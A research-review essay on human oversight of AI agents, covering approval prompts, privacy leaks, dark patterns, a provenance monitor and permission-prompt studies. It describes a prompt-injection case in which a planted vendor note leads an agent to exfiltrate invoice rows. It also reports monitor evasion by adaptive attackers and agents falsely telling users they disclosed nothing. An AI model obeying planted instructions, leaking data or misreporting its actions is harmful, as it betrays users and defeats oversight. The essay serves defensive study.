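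The safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave people no visible advantage. That is still surprising, because one might expect a programmer to recognise a suspicious package name. It fits the earlier research, which found experts as prone to complacency as novices. People with a master's degree or doctorate even did worse than people with less education, noticing something in 4.6% of tasks compared with 10.7%, and that gap is unlikely to be chance.

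Li and colleagues did not test security specialists as a group, so these results don't show how they would have done. An IT professional might maintain databases or build websites without ever having investigated an attack. Looking for signs of manipulation is a separate skill, and a security specialist might also be more inclined to ask where the agent got its information.

Li and colleagues leave open whether the paradox extends to experts in medicine, human resources or finance. A recruiter might see at once that the chosen candidate doesn't deserve first place, but she might also easily think of reasons to defend the agent's choice, since there are usually some.

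A trial without any attack makes the second possibility more worrying. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, studied 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what causes what. Each analysed data with an agent and recommended a policy. For several decisions along the way, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The practitioners followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

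Both options were reasonable, so these experts did not miss an error, and they may have been right to listen to a good argument. But an attacker who can tilt an agent's recommendation would benefit from reviewers who follow the agent on close calls and then remember its reasons as their own. The overrated job candidate in HAT-Lab is one such close call. By contrast, an expert who checks the sum behind a patient's depression score has a firm basis for disagreeing with the agent.

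### Habits that went with noticing

People who found the agent's output inconsistent with what they had expected were more likely to notice attacks. They noticed something in 24.3% of tasks, compared with 6.9% for everyone else. People with low trust during the task noticed something in 23.2% of tasks, compared with 7.0% for people with higher trust. Li and colleagues treat both inconsistency with expectations and trust as predictors of noticing, and conclude that a sceptical frame of mind protects people.

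People may instead have noticed the problem first and become sceptical as a result. In the published questionnaire, they rated the output's consistency and their trust in it after finishing the task, just before they were asked about anything unusual. Someone who had seen the German spelling in an English cover letter would naturally rate the letter low on both, so the correlation would be strong even if scepticism had no effect.

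Answers from before the tasks are more useful here, and they give a weaker result. People who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than the others (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale) and were more likely to have had a bad experience with it (81% against 65%). But in a separate analysis that divided people by initial trust, the low-trust and high-trust groups noticed problems about equally often, in 8.2% and 8.3% of tasks. Any effect of prior scepticism seems to be small.

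People's opinions of their own vigilance barely predicted whether they noticed problems. Three quarters said beforehand that they often or always double-checked AI output, but they noticed problems at practically the same rate as people who said they checked less. Confidence in spotting problems made no difference either. A manager choosing who should supervise an agent would learn little by asking the candidates how careful they are.

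Part of the reason may be what participants counted as checking. One "only checked the first few things if they matched" and trusted the rest. Another expected the agent to get the logic right and looked only for simple errors. Checking a sample is sensible when errors are spread evenly through the work, but it fails when an attacker needs only one bad item, or when the agent is reliable on routine invoices and unreliable on an unusual one at the end.

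Participants who said they relied on their own judgment of the output, a more concrete habit, noticed something in 19.6% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for all participants. The difference is modest, and people were again describing their approach after the event. But it suggests that reviewers could try deciding roughly what the answer should look like before reading the agent's version. For example, a recruiter could pick her own top three from the CVs, then compare them with the agent's ranking.

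### Practising on fake attacks

Li and colleagues propose that HAT-Lab could also serve as a "security flight simulator", where people encounter attacks safely and learn from their failures. Among participants who noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future. Some had moved from vague worries about privacy to specific ones, such as data leaking when an agent passes it between tools. About 85% of all participants said they were likely to recommend the exercise.

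The idea is attractive because people get little practice at handling rare failures, a problem Bainbridge identified in control rooms. An accountant could supervise an agent for a year without knowingly encountering a prompt injection, but in a simulator she could encounter three in an afternoon and find out afterwards what she had missed.

So far, though, there is only evidence that people *intend* to be more careful. Li and colleagues asked them straight after the experiment and did not test them again. The 90% also comes from people who noticed something, and they already differed from the rest before the experiment, for example in having had more bad experiences with AI. Comparing them with the people who missed the attacks, who most need the training, can't show what the exercise taught either group.

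Greater caution could also reflect only a lower threshold for refusing, with no improvement in d'. If so, people may well drift back to their old threshold after a few weeks of pointless refusals. Workplace security training offers a longer record of how such effects last.

A convincing test of the simulator would not be very hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign accountants to practise on fake attacks or read a page of advice, then give both groups new tasks a month later, some compromised and some clean. They would record each person's decisions as they were made, including how much clean work the person rejected. It would also help to include a group of security specialists and to add accounting errors, such as the double-counted credit note, to the tasks. Practice with planted text might help people recognise planted text without helping them catch accounting errors.

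## Email drafts and web forms: disclosures the approver could read

Most of the problems in HAT-Lab took some work to find, such as comparing prices or adding up a score, but a user can spot over-disclosure in an email draft just by reading it. If an agent is about to tell a user's colleagues about his student loans, he can see that in the draft, and he knows better than any security specialist whether he wants to share it. In experiments, people still missed many of these disclosures, even though approval ought to work well for them, at least when the leak doesn't build up over several steps.

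Agents often disclose personal information, so approvers have many chances to miss it. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) examined 10,659 agents that posted on one platform and found that 34.6% had revealed something about their owners at least once. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested three models on 20 office and household-style agent tasks with no attacker involved. Each model put personal data that the task didn't need into more than 80% of its requests to tools. An instruction to protect privacy reduced this to 36.0% for GPT-4o and 50.0% for Claude, but only to 76.2% for Llama. Those models are now old, but in *Capable but Careless* (2026), the newer Kimi K2.6 still disclosed too much in 81.3% of the tasks it took on in one group of scenarios.

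These rates depend on who decides what counts as too much disclosure. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a fertility clinic the details the clinic needs for a consultation. In a popular benchmark, a language model labelled her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant medical history as sensitive, so an agent would have lost marks for doing what she asked.

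### Choosing between two drafts

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, avoided this difficulty by letting each participant decide which disclosures were harmful. They assigned 300 people in the US to six writing tasks, 50 to each. Participants first wrote their own message, using the same made-up notes, calendar entries or chats that the agent had. They then saw the agent's draft and chose their own, the agent's or "both look good". The researchers didn't mention privacy until after participants had chosen.

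| Task | Private details in the agent's draft | Model | Harmful details that people put in their own drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update colleagues on Slack | The user's money troubles | GPT-3.5 | 42% |
| Post about a trip on Facebook | Flight, hotel and check-in time | Llama 70B | 23.3% |
| Advise a friend on a job application | A rival candidate's father was in hospital | GPT-3.5 | 3% |
| Post about recovery treatment, as a therapist | A named patient's progress | GPT-4 | 21% |
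| Tell your mother about work | Confidential company strategy | Claude Sonnet | 3% |
| Post literary news, as a book editor | Inside information about a coming release | Zephyr | 2% |

After participants chose a version, the researchers listed the private details and asked how harmful it would be to share each one. A detail counted as a harmful disclosure only if that participant rated it at least somewhat harmful. On average, participants' own drafts contained 15.7% of the details they considered harmful, while the versions they chose contained between 38.4% and 55.0%.

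The lower bound counts people as accepting the agent's draft only if they preferred it. The upper bound also counts those who answered "both look good", which is closer to how an approval prompt works, because the agent's draft goes out unless the user objects.

The 55.0% is probably too high. By Zhang, Guo and Li's own grouping, at least 151 of the 300 participants disclosed nothing they considered harmful. Of these, 71 had written a safe draft and rejected the agent's, and 80 saw no harm in any of the listed details. Even if everyone else had disclosed everything, the average would be just under 50%. The published figure seems to include 58 people who accepted the agent's draft but rated nothing in it harmful. Without them, the lower bound would probably fall, and the upper bound would be about 36%, which is still more than twice the rate in people's own drafts.

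Only 85 people (28.3%) both chose their own, safer draft and gave privacy as a reason. Another 38 preferred their own draft, mostly saying that it sounded more like them. None mentioned privacy, although they recognised the harm once the researchers pointed it out. Zhang, Guo and Li warn that such people could lose this accidental protection as the agents' writing improves. The agents' drafts came from models of 2024 or earlier, and today's models write much more naturally, so this may already have happened.

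Another 64 people accepted the agent's draft and later rated some of its contents as harmful. More than half of them had praised the draft as detailed and useful. In a post about a trip, the extra detail is the flight number and check-in time. A reviewer who judges a draft by its completeness may therefore like it better because it discloses more.

The study couldn't measure a false alarm rate because the researchers picked drafts that contained every listed private detail. Participants also couldn't edit the agent's draft, as many people would if a good email contained one bad sentence. Asking "how harmful" a disclosure would be may have led some people to see harm they otherwise wouldn't have seen.

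The bigger limitation in applying the results to domain experts is that participants didn't have to be therapists or editors. They only had to find the scenario relatable. Half of those playing the therapist saw no harm in telling Facebook that a named patient had been sober for 180 days, and one wrote their own post that named the patient and exaggerated the length of the patient's sobriety. Practising therapists have a professional duty of confidentiality and would presumably do better, but how much better is unknown, because knowing the rule helps only if they think of it while reading a warm, well-written post.

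### Secrets people had named themselves

In a follow-up study, *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 450 people for real information about themselves, including things they didn't want their colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then represented each person in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. For 150 participants, the agent had access to all of this information and included at least one of the private items in its messages.

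Afterwards, 94 of the 150 (63%) said that the messages had contained sensitive information. The other 56 had overlooked something they had marked as private in the same session of about 15 minutes. In real use, people don't usually mark information as private just before they review a message, so they might well notice less.

Unlike HAT-Lab, this experiment gives a rough false alarm rate. About 4–6% of participants whose agent had no access to the private items said they had seen sensitive information. A catch rate of 63% with a false alarm rate of 5% corresponds to a d' of about 2, as in Wixted's example. These rates are for whole five-message conversations, and some of the "false alarms" may have been justified objections to something else. Still, people seem to have been able to tell the difference but reluctant to object.

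The researchers also compared three ways of sharing control, with 50 people in each:

| Arrangement | Noticed a disclosure | Removed at least one private item |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every message | 31 | 30 |
| Agent pauses only when software detects a risk | 34 | 28 |
| Agent sends everything itself | 29 | Not possible |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that pausing only at detected risks helps people identify leaks, but a difference of three people is too small to support this. Slightly fewer people acted on what they saw with selective pausing. The comparison also favoured selective pausing because the researchers replaced participants who had never received a correct warning. In a product, the detector would have failed those people. The detector rarely raised a false alarm but missed about one disclosure in six.

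Selective pausing did make people feel more in control than approving every message did, even though it gave them less say over what was sent. As with the warnings in HAT-Lab, this feeling is not evidence that they supervised the agent better.

Of the 65 people who noticed a disclosure and could edit the messages, 58 removed something. So most of the failures came from people not noticing a disclosure.

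### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Web forms also put the evidence on the page, but the page's designer may not want anyone to read it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video pages, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on the other eight.

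Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the trick under supervision in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show improvement in 10 tasks, no change in four and a decline in two. The table lists the seven tasks with the most room for improvement and what Operator did when the researchers tested it without a supervisor.

| Trick | Avoided by people alone | Avoided when supervising | Operator without a supervisor |
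|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Button that leads somewhere unexpected | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided it |
| Pre-ticked box | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |

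The last column shows that Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 tricks without help, and in those tasks the supervised success rate was always above 90%. A supervisor could score well on the shopping basket just by letting a competent agent continue. Human judgment was needed in the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask, and these had the five lowest supervised success rates, averaging 54%. People working alone on the same tasks averaged 33%, so supervised runs went better, but people still fell for the trick almost half the time.

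Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the decline on registration could be due to chance results from one or two of them. The participants also watched recordings, and letting the video play counted as approval while skipping the task counted as disagreement. People often skipped when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Skipping protected them even if they hadn't identified the trick, but the study included no honest pages, so it couldn't measure how often the same caution would have stopped a harmless task.

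People reported being aware of a manipulative design in 34% of cases when they supervised the agent, compared with 41% when they worked alone. Several said they had looked only at the product or browser tab that Operator chose. One recalled that the agent had picked an item and "I did not even see other ones". Others focused on switching between a panel showing the agent's plan and another showing its actions, or on guessing why it had made a choice.

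Larger studies confirm that people often fall for manipulative designs. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), 200 people working without an agent fell for manipulative designs taken from real websites 33.4% of the time. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people and five agents avoided such designs about equally well. If a person and an agent tend to fall for the same tricks, having one check the other adds less protection than two reviewers might seem to provide.

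### Refusing data that the task doesn't need

When an approval prompt asks directly whether an agent may share a piece of data, the user has to know what the task requires, for instance whether a travel website needs a passport number for a domestic flight. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to answer such questions. In a quarter of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data the task didn't need. Participants had separately selected the data they thought each task required.

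| Whether the task needed the data | What the participant thought | Refused to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed | Not needed | 62.5% |
| Not needed | Needed | About 22% |
| Needed | Not needed | 32.9% |
| Needed | Needed | 11.0% |

People shared unnecessary data more than a third of the time even when they correctly saw that it was unnecessary, and more than three quarters of the time when they thought it was necessary. They also made many more false alarms (refusals to share data the task needed) when they had misjudged the task.

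The sensitivity of the information also influenced participants' decisions. They withheld a social security number in 46.3% of cases where the task required it, and shared the name of an online workspace in 88.9% of cases where it wasn't needed. Weighing sensitivity is a reasonable way to limit the worst damage, but it won't stop people from steadily releasing details that seem harmless. Real users would probably refuse less often, because the researchers had asked participants about their privacy concerns at the start and warned them at every question that the assistant might request too much.

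Wu and colleagues argue that agents need too many pieces of data for users to decide on each one. They built a tool that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of decisions it predicted with the highest confidence. Without a record of the person's earlier choices, accuracy was 66.9%. A record of one to four tasks raised this by 10.8 percentage points.

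The test was easier than real use would be because it included only decisions that people had marked "always share" or "never share", and left out those where they wanted the assistant to ask again. About 69% of the included decisions were to share, so a program that always shared would have been right more often than the tool was without a history. Even with a full history, the tool would have shared 15.2% of the items marked "never share".

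A more basic problem is that the tool learns what people choose, which isn't always what they would want on reflection. If someone routinely shares unnecessary data, the assistant would learn to do the same without asking. Zhang, Guo and Li make a related argument from the email drafts, where many people objected to a disclosure only after someone pointed it out. They suggest that agents learn from these informed preferences instead.

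### Looking where the tool points

Part of the gap between the drafts people wrote and the ones they accepted is probably because a writer has to decide to include each private detail, while a reviewer has to decide to take it out. Reviewers also tend to check the agent's work for the qualities they had in mind, such as a friendly tone or a low price, and privacy often isn't one of them.

Highlighting sensitive details can draw people's attention to them, but people may then stop looking elsewhere. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a study in which ten people used a chatbot with a panel that flagged sensitive details and offered to anonymise them. Without the panel, eight had shown no sign of thinking about privacy. With it, most anonymised at least some of the flagged items, but only one person looked for details the panel had missed.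 Four others noticed or suspected that it had missed some, including a bank account number and an insurance ID, but did nothing about them.

Help of this kind matters most when the disclosure is readable but not obvious. In an example from *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a guest asks a host for a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold and the grams of carbohydrate in the meals. None of these requests reveals much, but together they suggest diabetes. Four reviewers searched 200 messages for such combinations and scored 23.0 out of 100 on a measure that rewards complete finds and penalises false ones. The model Claude Opus 5 scored 60.1 on its own. When the reviewers could see its suggestions, they scored 53.7, because they kept most of them but rejected some correct ones and rarely added anything the model had missed.

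The reviewers had written the benchmark, so they knew what to look for. But the messages were artificial, and language models had helped decide which combinations of clues were revealing, which gave the model an advantage. An approver who knows the guest or the host might also recognise clues that a stranger wouldn't. Even so, an ordinary user who skims a draft for tone probably wouldn't do better than people searching for leaks.

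The agent's own account of what it did can also mislead users who rely on it. *AgentTell* (2026) studied browser agents that revealed private facts through their actions on websites, for example by choosing the registration page for a particular religious congregation. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user afterwards that it hadn't disclosed any personal details.

### Giving the agent less to disclose

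The follow-up by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of withholding items marked as private from the agent. In this test, with another 150 participants, none of those items appeared in the agent's messages, and 89% of people found the agent useful, compared with 81% for the one that had access to everything. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that web agents completed up to 17.9% more of their tasks when the researchers removed irrelevant information beforehand.

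A therapist who removes patients' names from her notes before asking an agent to write a public post doesn't have to spot a name in the draft later. Removing private facts beforehand doesn't work when the agent needs a fact for one step but must not repeat it in another, and Wu and colleagues found that people often misjudge what a task needs. But a domain expert is well placed to decide what the agent needs for her own work, and she can do so before there is a finished draft.

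## Sending a file to an approved recipient: four approval screens compared

An agent that adds up a company's supplier invoices has to read every invoice, even if only the totals may leave the company. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* works through this example and tests whether a better approval screen helps people catch a leak of other invoice data.

The user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent opens a vendor's note that contains planted instructions and follows them, copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks correct because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But approving it would send the auditor the rows that the user wanted to withhold.

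The researchers distinguish two kinds of violation. A local violation is evident from the request and its details, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. A cumulative violation is evident only when someone connects the request with earlier steps or with the material that went into a file. Highlighting the recipient's name helps with local violations but not with cumulative ones.

A finance manager who opened report.csv would probably catch this violation, because she would expect a few totals and find a long list of invoices. So the line between the two kinds depends partly on what the screen shows. She would miss some other cumulative violations even if she opened the file. For example, if she had told the agent to leave a disputed contract out of the figures, a total that included it would look like any other total.

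### Tracing where a file came from

The researchers' proposed screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, depends on a monitor, a separate program that records the agent's actions. The monitor logs what each tool call actually did and ignores the agent's own description of it. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor gives that file the ancestry of everything that went into it. For a file z′ made from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the rule is:

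L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L is the set of sources behind a file. If the agent copies invoice rows into a temporary file and then merges that file into report.csv, L for report.csv still includes the raw invoices.

Before an important action, the monitor compares the action's combined effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". In a test with no human reviewers, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It detected 48 without the ancestry links and 16 without its memory of earlier steps.

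In the invoice case, knowing where the data came from isn't enough to judge the attachment. The ledger shows the statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", which would also be true of a harmless sheet of totals. The decision depends on whether the agent added the rows up or copied them. The monitor is meant to take this into account, and the user can open the recorded steps behind the statement. But a manager who read only the statement might refuse a file she should have approved.

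### Results for the four screens

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with workflows of up to 12 steps.

- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
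- **Detailed prompt:** the exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient.
- **Chronological log:** those details, the user's original restriction and every recorded step in order.
- **Ledger:** the same facts as the log, but with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated in words. It did not tell people whether the action broke the user's rule.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d' | Median decision time | Workload score |
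|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The d' values are calculated from the approval rates, counting a refused harmful request as a catch and a refused legitimate request as a false alarm. They rise with each screen, which suggests that people got better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones rather than just refusing more often.

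The ledger group also refused more legitimate requests. If people with the conventional prompt had refused as many, while keeping their d' of 1.26, they would still have approved about 43% of the harmful requests. So greater readiness to refuse could explain the drop from 55% to 43%, and better discrimination the rest of the drop to 24%.

The overall drop in unsafe approvals is too large to be due to chance, but it is less certain how much of the drop each of these two explanations accounts for. Each d' is calculated from only 120 harmful and 120 legitimate requests. The margin of error on the difference between the lowest and highest d' values is about half a point, roughly as large as the difference.

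People made better decisions with the ledger, but they took about twice as long as with the conventional prompt and found the work considerably more demanding. For a manager who answers 40 prompts a day, the median times would add up to about 22 minutes with the ledger and 11 with the conventional prompt. The extra time seems worth spending to stop a leak, but busy people may not spend it on every prompt, especially if nearly all of them are harmless.

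### How much the ledger added

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. With the chronological log, the rate of unsafe approvals had fallen by 22.5 percentage points. Reorganising the same facts into the ledger reduced it by another 8.3 points, from 39 unsafe approvals to 29.

This last improvement could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and participants, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They acknowledge that the interval includes no effect. They did not preregister their analysis, and they don't say whether they assigned people to the screens at random. The evidence that the ledger saves time over the log is a little stronger. The median decision was 5.4 seconds faster, and the interval for that difference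 just excludes zero.

The extra information may help less when someone is supervising her own agent. Neither of the first two screens showed the user's restriction, and the participants were judging scenarios the researchers had written. The finance manager would have written "summary totals only" herself that morning and might well remember it. But she might have forgotten it by the final step of a long task, or a colleague might be approving requests in her place.

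The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of files. That's possible, but 7 of 30 is about 23%, close to the ledger's overall rate of unsafe approvals. The log's result is the unusual one, because people using it approved 32 of the 90 other harmful requests, or about 36%. The multi-step scenarios may have been easier for some other reason, but it's hard to tell from only 30 decisions per screen.

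The study did not break down any result by occupation or expertise, so its figures can't show whether accountants would have caught more of the purchasing violations or whether security specialists would have needed the ledger less.

### When attacks are rare

Half the requests in the study were harmful, a much higher share than in ordinary office work. If 5 in 1,000 requests were harmful and people kept the same approval rates, those using the conventional prompt would stop about two of the five and refuse 83 harmless requests. With the ledger, they would stop about four and refuse 141 harmless ones. The ledger would therefore prevent more harm, but on either screen only about one refusal in 38 would be justified.

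People probably wouldn't keep the same approval rates, either. In visual search studies, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. In some circumstances, people get into the habit of quickly answering that nothing is there. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets turn up in well below 1% of cases (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

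According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and has proved difficult to reduce. Approving a file transfer differs from searching an image, so the fourfold increase may not apply to file transfers. But a security specialist who reviews hundreds of harmless transfers for every bad one has no obvious protection against the effect.

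### Faster checking and false confidence

The ledger is one of several attempts to make an agent's trace easier to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants supervised or checked Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web, run code and use files.

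A complete trace can contain a subtle error without making it easy to find. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer, most often because the agent had failed to find the youth price and made an estimate. This happened six times. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

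The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. People rejected 9 of 23 wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 15 of 23 when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is weak. But people's explanations suggest why a flowchart might mislead them. Several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, even though the agent had carried out one of the steps badly.

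For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements with links to the relevant parts of the trace, and marked the requirements that the agent had apparently met with green ticks. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the original. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the original.

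The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had mistakenly rejected with the original display. The reported averages imply that people rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The new design made people faster, but it also made them more confident in answers they should have questioned.

The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. An accountant who saw a tick beside "includes all March invoices" could reasonably think this had been checked, when the tick was based only on the agent's account.

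There is good reason not to rely on an agent's account of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the recorded actions in 5,115 coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a report contained only about four claims. But reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed further from that plan. A hijacked agent has also departed from its plan, so its report might still say that it had prepared the totals, though this is a guess because the study covered ordinary coding work, not attacks.

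A shorter trace can help if it leaves out only what the user doesn't need. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 web-agent tasks and judged that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their tool shows the relevant web pages with the agent's searches and filters still in place, so a user can see, for example, that the agent looked for flats in the wrong city. In a study of 14 people, the tool reduced time and effort on tasks they completed correctly, but that comparison excludes cases where it might have led someone quickly to a wrong conclusion. The tool also found only 86.3% of the pages the researchers considered relevant, so a user could miss evidence without knowing it existed.

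The ledger avoids part of this problem because its monitor doesn't use the agent's account, but the monitor can also be wrong. In the test without reviewers, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Its detection rate for cumulative violations fell to 75% when attackers adapted to it and to 64% when parts of the record were missing. The test cases were scripted variants of 24 attacks, and real office software would probably be messier.

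The people who tested the ledger saw only correct statements, so the test doesn't show how they would react to a reassuring but false one. Their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did, but this could be because they were right more often. The researchers say that the next study should include wrong and incomplete summaries. Until someone runs that study, the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found is a serious concern for the ledger too.

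### What a manager can judge

Stating an action's effects turns a question about software into one the finance manager can answer, but the wording still matters. The ledger's example screen uses the sentence "The proposed send would transfer that artifact", which is not how she would describe emailing a spreadsheet. A clearer message would say that the attachment lists individual invoices with supplier names, that it will go to the auditor, and that she had asked for totals only. Automated approvers seem to benefit from the same kind of evidence, since *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that they decided better when they could see a command's observed effects.

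Once the manager knows what the file contains, she can judge things that the monitor can't. The auditor may have phoned to ask for the individual invoices, in which case she can relax her own rule. A file that contains only totals may also reveal too much, because if a supplier sent just one invoice that month, the supplier's total is the amount of that invoice. A monitor that checked only for totals would allow the file, but someone who knows the suppliers might stop it. A security specialist would be better placed to ask whether the monitor had recorded every step, but would probably have to ask the manager whether the figures were confidential.

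*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some idea of how well people without technical training judge plainly described actions. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent doing everyday tasks through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their d' was about 1.8, similar to the ledger's, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

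The average conceals large differences between actions:

| Action outside the assigned task | Approved by people who saw every action |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

Many people may have been happy for the agent to call the airport, even though they hadn't asked it to. They blocked about 68% of the other actions, but more than a third approved permanently deleting a work record that had nothing to do with the trip. Plain language makes a consequence easier to understand, but it doesn't ensure that the approver will ask whether the task requires the action.

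The ledger also needs a restriction to compare the action with, and people may be reluctant to set one. Yan asked another 35 participants to choose standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For 114 of the 140 rules, they chose "Ask me first" over always or never allowing the action. When the agent later asked about excessive actions, they approved two thirds of them. Even for private data, where "Never" would have stopped every excessive action without blocking any necessary work, only 10 of the 35 chose it. The manager's instruction here, "Summary totals only", is unusually clear. If she had written "send the auditor what she needs", the monitor would have had no firm rule to apply, and the manager would have had to decide.

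The ledger would not help her catch the double-counted credit note. The file would come from the right sources and go to the right person, but the total would still be wrong.

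## Dangerous commands among routine ones: Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, its agent for programmers, was closer to ordinary work than the test of the four approval screens, in which half the requests were harmful. Each participant answered a series of permission prompts, all routine except one for a dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused that command.

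Anthropic published this result in August 2026, when it announced that automatic screening would become the default in Claude Code. The classifier, the language model that does the screening, blocked 89% of the same commands.

### One dangerous prompt per person

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a "clearly dangerous" command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, because only the prompt's text had changed.

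Each tester saw one such command, so 1,053 is both the number of people and the number of dangerous prompts. Anthropic also reported how often the person and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

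Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. People refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The missed commands may have looked more ordinary, or some may have been less dangerous than their label suggests.

Anthropic describes the testers as professionals, and the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduced, calls them "paid developers". The published results have no breakdown by experience, and nothing suggests that Anthropic recruited security specialists or people from other professions. Most developers should recognise a clearly dangerous command if they read it, so the low catch rate probably has more to do with attention than with knowledge. An accountant would have the same trouble paying attention and would also struggle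 to interpret the command. She might refuse more often because the text looked strange, but she would also refuse harmless commands.

Anthropic doesn't list the commands or say who judged them dangerous. If the researchers picked commands from the categories the classifier's rules cover, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company, the classifier had an advantage.

The study also has no false alarm rate for either side, although the harmless prompts in each session could have supplied one for the testers. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers did the same and all those refusals were mistakes, their d' was about 0.8. If they wrongly refused only 1%, it was about 1.2, practically the same as for people with the plainest screen in the ledger study, who caught 45% of harmful requests. The tasks were very different, so this comparison is rough. But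 the testers may have been almost as good as those people at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and just much readier to approve, which would fit the research on rare targets.

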